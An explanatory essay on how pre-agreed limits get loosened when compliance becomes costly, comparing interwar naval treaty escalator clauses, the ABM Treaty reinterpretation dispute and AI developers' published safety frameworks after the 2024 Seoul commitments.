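# How pre-agreed thresholds are changed when compliance becomes costly: arms control treaties, corporate codes and AI safety frameworks

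## What a pre-agreed threshold is and how it can be changed

A pre-agreed threshold is a limit that parties set before anyone has reached it, together with a statement of what must happen when someone does. Between the world wars, navies had limits on tonnage, and European armies later had limits on tanks and artillery. Banks have set themselves climate targets with deadlines. Since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published similar policies. The limit in these policies is something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the consequence is protections that the developer must have in place.

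When compliance becomes burdensome, a party can openly break the limit or try to change its number, how it is measured, what it covers, when it applies or what happens when it is crossed. Any such change is a re-specification, whether it relaxes or tightens the rule. A re-specification is a loosening if it permits something the earlier text forbade or removes a duty it imposed. Loosenings are harder to judge than breaches because the party that obtains one is usually in compliance afterwards, and because some loosenings repair a limit that was wrong from the start.

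### The parts of a threshold

In an invented treaty, two states agree that from 1 January next year neither will hold more than 100 units of some weapon. Inspectors count the units twice a year at declared bases. A state over the limit must scrap the excess within twelve months, and until it does, the other state may suspend its own limit. A joint commission settles disputes.

Even this short text has six parts. The first is the limit of 100 units, and the second is the measurement, a count by inspectors at declared bases. The third is coverage, meaning which objects count as "units" and which states the treaty binds. The other three are the date, the consequence (scrapping, and a rival that is no longer bound) and who decides, here the commission. People remember the number, but the other parts can matter as much. If inspectors never visit undeclared bases, the treaty in practice limits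 only what a state keeps at declared ones. If each state judges its own count, the state that would have to scrap units also decides whether it has too many.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similar list for AI companies' policies. It counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters the scope, threshold or trigger, actor, obligation strength, disclosure scope or consequence. Obligation strength is how binding the commitment is, from "must" down to "may". It belongs with the consequence, because a duty that has become optional no longer has a fixed consequence. Disclosure scope is what a company promises to tell outsiders, and its closest counterpart is the treaty's inspections.

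### Why parties fix limits early and regret them later

Much of a limit's effect comes before anyone reaches it. A state that believes its rival will stop at 100 weapons can plan for that number and build fewer of its own. Limits are also easier to agree on when they are set early. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on such rules for AI, points out that people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who expect it never can accept the same conditional rule, because the second group expects to pay for little beyond the testing. A company that knows the limit in advance also knows how much security it must have built, and roughly by when.

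These benefits come early, and most of the burden comes late. This creates a problem that economists call time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but once there are houses, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never build the dams, people who expect it to do whatever is best at the time will build houses anyway, and the government will then build the dams.

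Two periods are enough to make the argument. A policymaker planning at the outset chooses the second-period policy both for its effects in that period and for its influence on what people do in the first, because they anticipate it. By the second period, people have already acted, so the policy can no longer influence what they did. A different policy is then best, unless people's early decisions did not depend on the later policy or made no difference to the result.

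The result does not require policymakers to be short-sighted or dishonest. *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004), the Nobel Prize organisation's account of the work for general readers, stresses that it does not depend on policymakers wanting something different from what citizens want. It gives the example of a government that promises a tax cut on investment, then withdraws it after firms have invested in order to raise revenue.

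The invented treaty has the same structure. Once its rival has stopped at 100, a state has already had much of the benefit of its own promise, and what remains is the burden of keeping it. The comparison is imperfect, because the rival can start building again next year and a state that hopes to sign other treaties has a reputation to protect. Some advance promises survive. Kydland and Prescott note that once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse it a patent, yet few people would seriously propose this, and they argue instead about how long patents should last.

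In a footnote to their 1977 paper, Kydland and Prescott write that uncertainty is not the central issue, because a plan can consist of instructions that depend on what one later observes. A threshold is an instruction of that kind, such as "if the count passes 100, scrap the excess." So if the event the drafters planned for happens, that alone is not a new reason to change the rule, though news that they misjudged something may be.

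Rigid rules leave little room to respond to unexpected events. Partly for this reason, legislators in New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area later handed monetary policy decisions to independent central banks and gave them a price-stability objective in advance.

### Seven ways to change a threshold

Suppose that when the treaty takes effect, one of the two states holds 110 units, 95 in service and 15 in reserve. That is 10 over the limit. The state could scrap 10 units or seek one of seven changes.

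| Change | In the example | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the number | The limit goes from 100 to 110 | 110 held, 110 allowed |
| Change the counting rule | Reserve units stop counting | 110 held, 95 counted, 100 allowed |
| Narrow the definition | "Unit" now means a weapon above a certain weight, and 12 of the 110 are lighter | 110 held, 98 counted, 100 allowed |
| Grant an exemption | Ten units on one remote border fall outside the limit, for this state only | 110 held, 100 counted, 100 allowed |
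| Move the date | The limit takes effect three years later | 110 held, no limit until then |
| Weaken the consequence | A state over the limit must report the excess instead of scrapping it | 110 held, still 10 over, a report due |
| Withdraw | The state gives notice and leaves | 110 held, no limit |

In every row, the state has the same number of weapons the day after the change as the day before, but what it is allowed to do next differs from row to row.

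The effect of changing the counting rule is easy to underestimate. The state needed room for 10 units above the limit of 100. Once the 15 in reserve stop counting, it is 5 under the limit, so it can add 5 more in service and hold 115 in all. Raising the limit to 110 would have looked worse and allowed fewer units. The new rule also leaves the reserve unlimited, so the state can keep 100 units in service and any number in storage while complying on paper with the unchanged limit.

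Narrowing the definition has similar lasting effects. Inspectors may still ask to see a reserve unit that no longer counts, but the treaty doesn't cover a weapon outside the definition at all, so designers have a strong incentive to build the next one just below the weight line. An exemption has a more limited effect if the text caps it at ten units, although the other state will probably want one too. Setting a new date is easy, and the parties can move it again. If the consequence is weakened, the state still doesn't comply but faces a smaller penalty. Withdrawal is the most visible of the seven changes and also frees the rival from its obligations, which may be why a state would try something else first.

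Some of these changes are reinterpretations, which need no new text. If the treaty limits "units held" and the state announces that a weapon in storage is not "held", the count falls to 95. Where the wording does change, the effect can depend on small words. Zhu treats a list that follows "including" as defining what a commitment covers, so removing a named item is a material change, but treats a list that follows "for example" as only illustrating the rule.

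### Telling a loosening from a correction

A change to a threshold can be both a loosening and a correction, because "loosening" describes the direction of the change and "correction" describes the reason for it. In a particular case, it helps to ask what the change newly permits, whether new evidence or a new compliance burden prompted it, who approved it, and whether the party disclosed it.

Identifying what a change permits mostly involves comparing the old and new texts and listing what the party may now do that it could not do before. In the reserve example, the party may keep 15 more weapons, and later perhaps many more, which is enough to establish that the threshold was loosened. The remaining questions concern whether the loosening was also justified.

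Evidence and cost are harder to separate because they tend to arise together. If inspectors find that the reserve units have no engines and would need two years of work before anyone could use them, that is evidence that the original count measured the wrong thing. But if the finance ministry has just worked out the price of scrapping ten units, the state is under cost pressure, which has no bearing on whether the limit was well drawn. A useful check is to ask whether the state would have proposed the same change if it had held 90 units.

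The state might approve the change itself, obtain its rival's consent, or ask the commission. A rival's consent is a weaker check if the rival receives the same concession. The argument about time inconsistency is one reason the choice of approver matters, because the party that bears the burden of compliance is the most tempted to revise the threshold.

Zhu offers a strict test for disclosure. A change is announced if someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its class but omits the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if an account exists but does not identify the change even by class. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification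 with one by the AI developer Anthropic, which removed a promise to pause and came with extensive public reasoning. Publishing reasons lets outsiders argue with them, which is an advantage, but it does not restore the promise or make loosening it right.

A change can correct a rule and loosen it at the same time. If the reserve units really have no engines, it makes sense to stop counting them. But the negotiators presumably chose the limit of 100 with reserves in mind. If each state normally kept about 15 units in reserve, the limit would also have to drop to about 85 to keep the rule equally strict. A state that stops counting reserves but keeps the limit at 100 has corrected the measurement and loosened the rule.

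This mixture also occurs in real policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy attached such burdensome duties to higher thresholds that the company had an incentive not to declare them crossed. If the argument is right, a lighter consequence might lead the company to measure more honestly, but it would also permit what the old text forbade. Zhu takes a cautious approach to a related problem. When a single revision strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, he records it as weakened and flags the mixture.

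### AI safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards each one requires. Its core is a set of if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. The threshold therefore depends on what the model can do, regardless of its size, price or intended use.

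The Carnegie Endowment primer gives an example of an if-then commitment. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

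It is hard to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. A conclusive experiment would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, then check whether they produce the weapon more often than a control group, but nobody can run it. Developers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in. When the primer appeared, though, the most common tests were simpler, such as questions on chemistry and biology, and were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but a good score doesn't show whether the model has reached it. Results also vary with the prompts, extra training and tools that testers give the model, so a framework may set its warning level below the point of real danger.

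The safeguards are hardly more settled. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask, and hire "red teams" to try to get past both, but how much of this is enough is still a matter of judgement.

A count of weapons leaves some room for argument, and a capability test leaves much more. The primer warns that many current tests and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Frameworks will therefore probably need frequent correction, but each correction is also an opportunity to loosen them. The primer also predicts that once enough money is at stake, companies will race for it whatever they have voluntarily promised.

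Governments turned the idea into a common promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's opening day, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more signatories by 7 February 2025.

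*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, fixes some parts of a threshold and leaves others open. Signatories promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. The text sets no number or test. It requires only that someone be able to assess whether a company has breached its threshold, and it lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which they release a model. Home governments are to have input "as appropriate", but the company decides. The text defines a "frontier" model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so a model can stop being covered simply because better ones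 appear.

The Seoul text also allows that companies' approaches "may evolve", and the companies promise to give the public an update, with reasons, when they do. The text gives nobody outside the company a say in approving the change.

The frameworks that followed vary widely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. For the highest risk tier, Meta's policy was to stop development, whereas the chip company Nvidia asked for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee. Most frameworks lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power. But the thresholds have had some effect, since in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that new models had crossed one. There are still few outside checks on whether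 companies follow their frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits.

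## Battleship limits and the escalator clause, 1922–1938

Between the world wars, the main naval powers agreed to limit the size of warships and their guns. They also wrote escape clauses, which let a party relax a limit under stated conditions without leaving the agreement. Contemporaries called these "escalator" clauses because when one party raised a limit, the others could do the same.

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan agreed the first limits in the Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922. They hoped to preserve peace and reduce the burdens of competition in armament, according to the preamble in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The treaty limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, to a displacement of 35,000 tons and guns with a bore of up to 16 inches. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch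 guns. It also capped each fleet's total tonnage of capital ships, in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

### What counted as a ton

A ship displaces its own weight in water, so the negotiators had to define what it would have on board when its displacement was measured. "Standard displacement" meant the ship complete, crewed and ready for sea, with its ammunition, food and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for its boilers). Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes the definition as a compromise that made a fight between an American ship and an Italian one more even. American ships needed fuel to cross oceans, and counting it towards the limit would have left less weight for guns and armour.

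A ship could weigh much more at sea than it did under the treaty's definition. The American cruiser Pensacola, completed in 1930, had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons, under the 10,000-ton limit, but weighed 11,512 tons fully loaded.

The US Navy stretched the rules further with the aircraft carrier Lexington. The treaty limited carriers to 27,000 tons but let each power have two of up to 33,000, which it could convert from unfinished capital ships. The navy had begun Lexington as a battlecruiser, and its designers could not get the converted ship below about 36,000 tons. Another provision let the parties add up to 3,000 tons when rebuilding existing ships, for protection against air and submarine attack, such as bulges along the hull or thicker decks. Lexington was not finished, but the navy applied this allowance anyway. It listed the ship at 33,000 tons, with a footnote explaining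 that this figure excluded the protective weight. Lexington weighed about 36,000 tons by the treaty's own measure and more than 40,000 with its fuel. The navy had reinterpreted the limit without changing it, though it disclosed this in the footnote.

### The first escalator

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines by capping the total tonnage that the United States, Britain and Japan could have in each class. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty, so Article 21 addressed the risk that they would keep building while the other three were held to fixed totals.

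Under the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, a party could build extra tonnage if it concluded that new building by an outside power had materially affected its national security. It first had to tell the other parties how much it needed, in which class and why. The others could respond with a proportionate increase in the same class. Nobody had to approve the first party's judgement, and the article set no ceiling on the increase.

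Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its quota of 150,000 tons. The United States announced, "very reluctantly", that it would do the same, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Japan chose to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, according to *Old Naval Vessels*, a wire report in Papers Past. The submarines seem inconsistent with a clause that let other countries respond only in the same class, and they show how using the clause for one type of ship could loosen the limit on another.

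The powers took the procedure seriously. The US State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists two dozen telegrams, notes and memoranda on these old ships between April and December 1936. The Japanese ambassador was still giving formal notice two days before the treaty expired at the end of that year. Saito's letter, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, said that because Britain was keeping five old cruisers, Japan would keep one, the 3,120-ton Tsushima.

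### The 14-inch gun limit

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end its participation in the Washington treaty, and its delegates walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936. Only the United States, France and Britain, with several dominions and India, signed the new treaty that March. It set limits on individual ships but not on the total size of each fleet.

Article 4 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) kept the 35,000-ton limit for capital ships and cut the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14. But the calibre limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the lower figure by the time the treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. No party had to invoke this provision or give reasons.

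Britain had pressed for the smaller gun largely to save money, according to the historian Matthew Wright on the website Navy General Board. In January 1937 Britain planned to warn Tokyo that Japan might soon be the only major power opposing the limit. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, summarised the message in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Britain would ask Japan to do nothing that would make others invoke the escalator clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

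Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* that Japan had replied that it would not accept limits on the type of ship without limits on the number. A navy that expects to be outnumbered has an interest in making each of its ships more powerful. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that the Japanese government had formally declined the 14-inch limit on 27 March (Hansard, 1937). The limit returned to 16 inches a few days later.

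The change came too late for Britain. Wright explains that the Admiralty had expected Japan to refuse and hoped to put 16-inch guns on the battleships of its 1937 programme. But heavy guns took so long to make that the Admiralty had to order them by late 1936, when Japan had still not answered. So it ordered three more ships like the two it had already planned, and all five battleships of the King George V class carried 14-inch guns.

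The United States had more time. In June 1937 it was still asking the other Washington powers to keep to 14-inch guns, although the treaty now permitted 16-inch ones. It had to choose the guns for two new battleships and wanted replies before 21 June, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Japan refused again, and the US Navy gave the two North Carolina-class ships nine 16-inch guns each instead of the planned twelve 14-inch guns. Their armour, however, was still designed to resist 14-inch shells.

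Britain and the United States both wanted the lower limit, and both were ready to abandon it if Japan refused. They acted differently because Britain had to place its orders before the deadline, not because it respected the limit more.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Wright points out that the reversion in Article 4 covered only guns, so Japan's refusal did not automatically raise the tonnage limit too, although some books state that it did. A party that wanted to build a bigger ship had to invoke Article 25, which was stricter than its 1930 predecessor. It now applied only after a power outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits. A party that thought its security required a response then had to notify the others of exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits, and why. All the parties had to consult to keep departures to a minimum. Three months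 after the first notice, every party was free to depart, unless they had agreed otherwise. The AI frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI would later contain clauses that also depend on what rivals do.

Under the treaty text, the limits lapsed if the talks failed, so the party that wanted the largest ships could wait for that to happen. Wright reverses this rule, describing the right to depart as dependent on the agreement of all the signatories.

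In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan to disclose its building plans. *Strong Cruisers*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, described the British note as virtually an ultimatum. Japan refused, and the three powers could not prove their suspicions. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any outside power had exceeded the limits. In *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, Johnson noted that the French could not confirm the reports either. Johnson also reported that the Japanese ambassador in London had asked, in confidence, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British wanted a statement that Japan had no such ships built, under construction or planned, together with maximum tonnages and gun calibres.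 They had little hope of getting one, and the exchange produced no agreement.

In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed using Japan's refusal as the justification, by telling the other parties that its silence left them no alternative but to accept the reports of oversized ships. He thought it would be legally safer to use Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances. Yet that article released a party only from the building programme it had declared for the year, and did not mention the limits on size. Either way, the parties were relaxing a condition they had written two years earlier. The reports were true. Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, and its standard displacement would exceed 60,000 tons.

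The talks opened on 31 March 1938, with the United States opposed to any new ceiling. At a meeting in April, the British argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none, according to Kennedy's *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. The French feared that without a published limit, other continental navies would build bigger ships and might extend the race to smaller classes. Britain also had a practical worry, because its dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide, which ruled out the 45,000-ton ship that American negotiators had in mind. Wright reports that the British wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons and that their chief naval designer thought they could accept 43,000 if pushed.

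In their final offer in May, the Americans said they would accept a limit of 45,000 tons and nothing lower. If the others disagreed, "each power would retain complete freedom", as Hull put it in a later telegram to Kennedy. On 30 June the United States, Britain and France signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons.

| | Largest battleship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
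| London treaty as signed, 1936 | 35,000 tons | 14 inches, if all the Washington powers agreed |
| From April 1937 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Protocol of June 1938 | 45,000 tons | 16 inches |

Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament the same day that the new limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest on which the powers could agree. He promised that Britain would, for the present, build nothing above 40,000 tons, and said he hoped other European navies would do the same (Hansard, 1938). The final 1938 design for Britain's next battleships, the Lion class, slightly exceeded this voluntary limit, at around 40,550 tons.

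### Breaches that nobody declared

Britain also signed a matching protocol with Germany on 30 June. Germany had accepted limits through its own agreements with Britain, and it declared its new battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but the ship's true standard displacement was about 41,000. Italy, a party to the Washington treaty, declared the same figure for Littorio, which was laid down in 1934 and displaced more than 40,000 tons. Among cruisers, Naval Gazing describes Japan's Mogami class as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. Japan's Yamato was far larger than any of these ships but broke no treaty limit, because the earlier treaties had lapsed by the time Japan began it and Japan had not signed the new one.

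The treaties required governments to state what they were building, but provided no inspectors to check their statements. In Wright's account, only Britain, France and the United States felt bound by the limits. The others' cheating was hard to challenge, because doing so meant accusing a government of breaking international law, and the evidence was not available.

The new ceiling was higher than the true weight of both Bismarck and Littorio. Germany accepted it in June, and Italy joined the protocol in December. Neither government had to admit a breach, and the rules now allowed a battleship of 41,000 tons. The parties had intended the change as a response to Japan, but it also removed much of the reason to expose the two breaches in Europe.

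### Orderly adjustment or the end of limitation

The clause made the remaining parties talk before they built, and the talks persuaded the United States to accept a ceiling, which it had at first rejected. Hull attributed this shift largely to British arguments. Wright reports that American designers' first sketches for a faster battleship started at just over 49,000 tons, and the navy then built the Iowa class to the 45,000-ton limit. The later Montana class, designed without a treaty limit, came to about 60,000 tons but was never built. The ceiling therefore probably made the ships that were built somewhat lighter. The parties also left the limits on carriers and submarines in place, although Article 25 would have let them depart from those too. The collapse that Britain had predicted in January 1937 did not follow directly from using the clause.

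Still, the party with the largest plans had demanded the 45,000-ton limit, which was more than Britain could build. The limit did little to restrain anyone else. The Soviet Union accepted it in a protocol with Britain on 6 July 1938, and nine days later laid down a battleship whose design exceeded 55,000 tons.

Christopher Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (1982) dates the end of naval limitation to 1936, two years before the protocol. Hall concludes that the system failed to halt naval rivalry, and that its breakdown showed how vulnerable arms limits are when they are neither geographically nor technically comprehensive. But he credits it with letting Britain yield naval supremacy to the United States with little friction. Ernest Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (1966) concludes that disarmament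 conferences were least likely to succeed when antagonism between nations was deepest.

On this evidence, the escalator clause formalized the end of the 35,000-ton limit but did not cause it. Japan's departure had already put the limit under pressure, and without an escape clause the United States would probably have left the treaty or broken it. The procedure worked among three governments that did not expect to fight one another, but it did not bind Japan, whose warship building they feared.

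The new ceiling lasted fourteen months before war broke out in Europe, and the treaty allowed any party at war to suspend its obligations. By then Britain, France and the United States had begun only two battleships designed to exceed 35,000 tons, Britain's Lion and Temeraire, and neither was finished.

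## The line between permitted and forbidden missile defence: the ABM Treaty, 1985–2002

Unlike the naval treaties of the 1930s, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, had no clause that let a party relax a limit and stay in the agreement. A party that wanted looser limits could propose an amendment. It could also leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", as Hildreth explains in *The Reagan Administration Posture Toward the ABM Treaty* (1987). Two American governments instead tried to change what the treaty covered, the Reagan administration by reinterpreting it unilaterally and the Clinton administration by agreement with Russia.

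### What the treaty limited and what it left undefined

The treaty dealt with defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range nuclear weapons that each side aimed at the other's homeland. If one side could shoot these down, the other would probably build more of them to get through. To prevent that race, the parties agreed not to defend their whole territory. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, explains that the treaty allowed each side two defended sites, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each, and that a 1974 protocol cut the number of sites to one. In Article V, the parties also undertook not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land (Christian Science Monitor, *ABM Treaty excerpts*).

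The treaty's limits on ABM systems did not apply to defences against aircraft or shorter-range missiles, so Article VI was meant to stop a party from building a strategic defence under another name. It forbade the parties to give other systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or to test such systems "in an ABM mode". But the treaty set no numerical threshold for either prohibition and did not define a strategic missile.

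The negotiators roughly understood strategic missiles to be those covered by the agreement on offensive weapons that they signed at the same time. For land-based missiles, that meant a range of at least 5,500 km, the distance between the two countries. Submarines could sail closer, and the agreement also covered some that carried the Soviet SS-N-5, which had a range of only 1,400 km.

The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told the Senate in 1972 that the upper limits for a non-ABM test should be a target speed of 2 km per second and an interception altitude of 40 km. The United States used this "Foster box" only to decide which tests needed closer legal review. The US and Soviet governments agreed a definition of "tested in an ABM mode" in 1978 but kept it secret, and each applied it to its own programmes.

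### The broad interpretation of 1985

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), included lasers and other weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on "new physical concepts", as Harbour recounts in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*.

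The argument was about two passages. Article II defined an ABM system as one to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty, dealt with future systems based on "other physical principles". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, it required the parties to discuss specific limits on such a system if anyone created one.

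On the traditional reading, the word "currently" showed that the three components were just the technology of 1972. A laser that could destroy strategic missiles also counted as an ABM system, so Article V banned testing one in space. Statement D applied only to new devices at fixed sites on land, which the parties could develop and test but not deploy without further agreement.

The broad reading treated the list as complete, so that lasers fell outside Article V and only Statement D governed them. Senate Republican staff made this case in a study, and McConnell (1987) put its findings into the Congressional Record in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. The staff argued that if Article II covered future systems, Article III would already ban their deployment and Statement D would be superfluous. They also cited the negotiating record. By their account, Soviet negotiators repeatedly refused explicit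 limits on future systems in Article V, and accepted "currently consisting of" only after the Americans assured them that the parties would settle any such limits elsewhere. Even so, the staff thought that deploying future systems would probably require amending the treaty or withdrawing from it.

The argument that the note would be superfluous is weaker than it looks, because the note would repeat a ban but also add a duty to hold talks. The claim about what Soviet negotiators refused is more serious, but it depended on secret papers.

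The broad reading loosened the treaty greatly by removing the ban on testing. Biden and Ritch, in *The Treaty Power* (1989), explain that the drafters had banned tests as well as deployment because a country might move quickly, and perhaps secretly, from a successful test to a nationwide system. Their account is partisan, since Joseph Biden, then a senator, led the opposition to the broad reading with help from John Ritch, a Senate aide, but it is also the fullest record of how the Senate responded.

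The new interpretation came before the traditional one had begun to constrain SDI. A declassified memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian advised that the traditional interpretation was sufficient for SDI's planned five-year, $26 billion programme, even if Congress funded it in full. It also warned that literal readings could help Moscow. The American complaint about a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk depended on reading one of the agreed statements in the light of the whole treaty, while the Soviet defence relied on its wording alone.

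The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, an advocacy paper supporting SDI, argued that the restrictive reading kept the United States from testing space-based rockets under real conditions or bringing airborne sensors up to full ABM performance. Some officials had disliked the treaty before SDI existed. According to Hildreth, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress in 1982 that he was sorry the treaty did not expire.

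### Sofaer, Nunn and the Senate's record

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's chief lawyer, made the legal case. He first claimed that the two powers had never agreed to ban the testing of space-based and other mobile systems that used new physical principles. He added that the evidence given to the Senate in 1972, when it consented to the treaty, supported this reading. When critics showed that it did not, he called the evidence ambiguous and turned to a constitutional argument.

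This second argument became known as the Sofaer Doctrine. The White House later held that what officials had told the Senate about a treaty bound the president only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it. Biden and Ritch object that almost nothing could meet this test, because senators seldom debate a point everyone agrees on. The Senate's understanding of the least controversial parts of a treaty would therefore be the hardest to prove, which would make those parts the easiest to reinterpret.

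Senator Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat and the Senate's leading voice on defence, reviewed the negotiating papers and the ratification record and concluded in 1987 that the traditional, narrow reading was correct. The strongest evidence on the ratification record came from supporters of the broad reading. Sofaer wrote to Nunn in March 1987 that his 1985 analysis had not given "a complete portrayal" of the Senate proceedings, and he blamed young lawyers on his staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, Senator Pete Wilson, another supporter, argued that the American negotiators had failed to get the Soviets to agree to the narrow reading but told the Senate they had succeeded. If he was right, the Senate had consented to the narrow reading.

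The negotiating record is harder to judge, because senators who read the same papers disagreed about them. A senator writing in the New York Review of Books described such records as disorganised and pointed out that nobody compiles them as a guide to interpretation. But the Reagan administration's reports to Congress had described the treaty in the traditional way until the 1984 fiscal year. The Soviet government still insisted on that reading, which makes it difficult to see the 1985 change as the correction of a mistake.

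### How Congress closed the route

Congress acted first through the defence budget. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin amended the defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 to block any SDI test that only the broad interpretation would have allowed. The amendment settled whether those tests could go ahead, but not which interpretation of the treaty was legally correct.

The legal question came up again with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan wanted the Senate to approve in time for a summit in Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Stall New Arms Pact* reported that Nunn had threatened to demand the whole negotiating record, which would take time, unless the Senate could rely on what officials told it. On 26 May 1988 the Senate voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition that Biden had drafted.

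Under the condition, the United States must interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate jointly understood it when the Senate gave its consent. That shared understanding is based first on the text, and then on what the president's representatives told the Senate the text meant. The president may not adopt a different interpretation unless the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a statute. The next day the Senate voted 67 to 30 to reject an amendment that would have added Sofaer's three tests to the condition.

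The condition formally governed only the INF Treaty. Its sponsors cited the Constitution in the text so that its principle would also apply to other treaties, including the ABM Treaty. Reagan (1988) replied that a Senate condition could not change how the Constitution allocates powers, but he expected the disagreement to have no practical effect on the INF Treaty.

A reasonable objection to this was that the other party to a treaty does not attend Senate hearings and may have agreed to a different meaning from the one senators heard. Sofaer's side warned that the United States could end up under a stricter treaty than its rival. Nunn admitted that such a mismatch would be "a first-class royal mess", according to the essay in the New York Review of Books. But in the ABM case the Soviet Union held the stricter view, so accepting Sofaer's reading would have created the mismatch. The condition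 took the decision away from the officials who wanted to run the tests and gave legislators a share in it, though it gave the other party no vote.

### THAAD and the problem of shorter-range missiles

The treaty next came under pressure from "theatre" defences, which are designed to stop missiles used within a regional war. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries had limited success against them. The United States was already developing better theatre defences. The most mature of the advanced systems was the Army's Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), whose interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 km per second.

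THAAD was not designed to stop Russian strategic missiles, but it could have become illegal under the ABM Treaty if any missile with a range of more than 1,400 km counted as strategic. That threshold came from an old Soviet submarine missile that was no longer in service. China's CSS-2, a theatre missile, had a range of 3,500 km, so a defence designed or tested against it might have counted as an ABM system. Article V banned all mobile land-based ABM systems, and THAAD was mobile.

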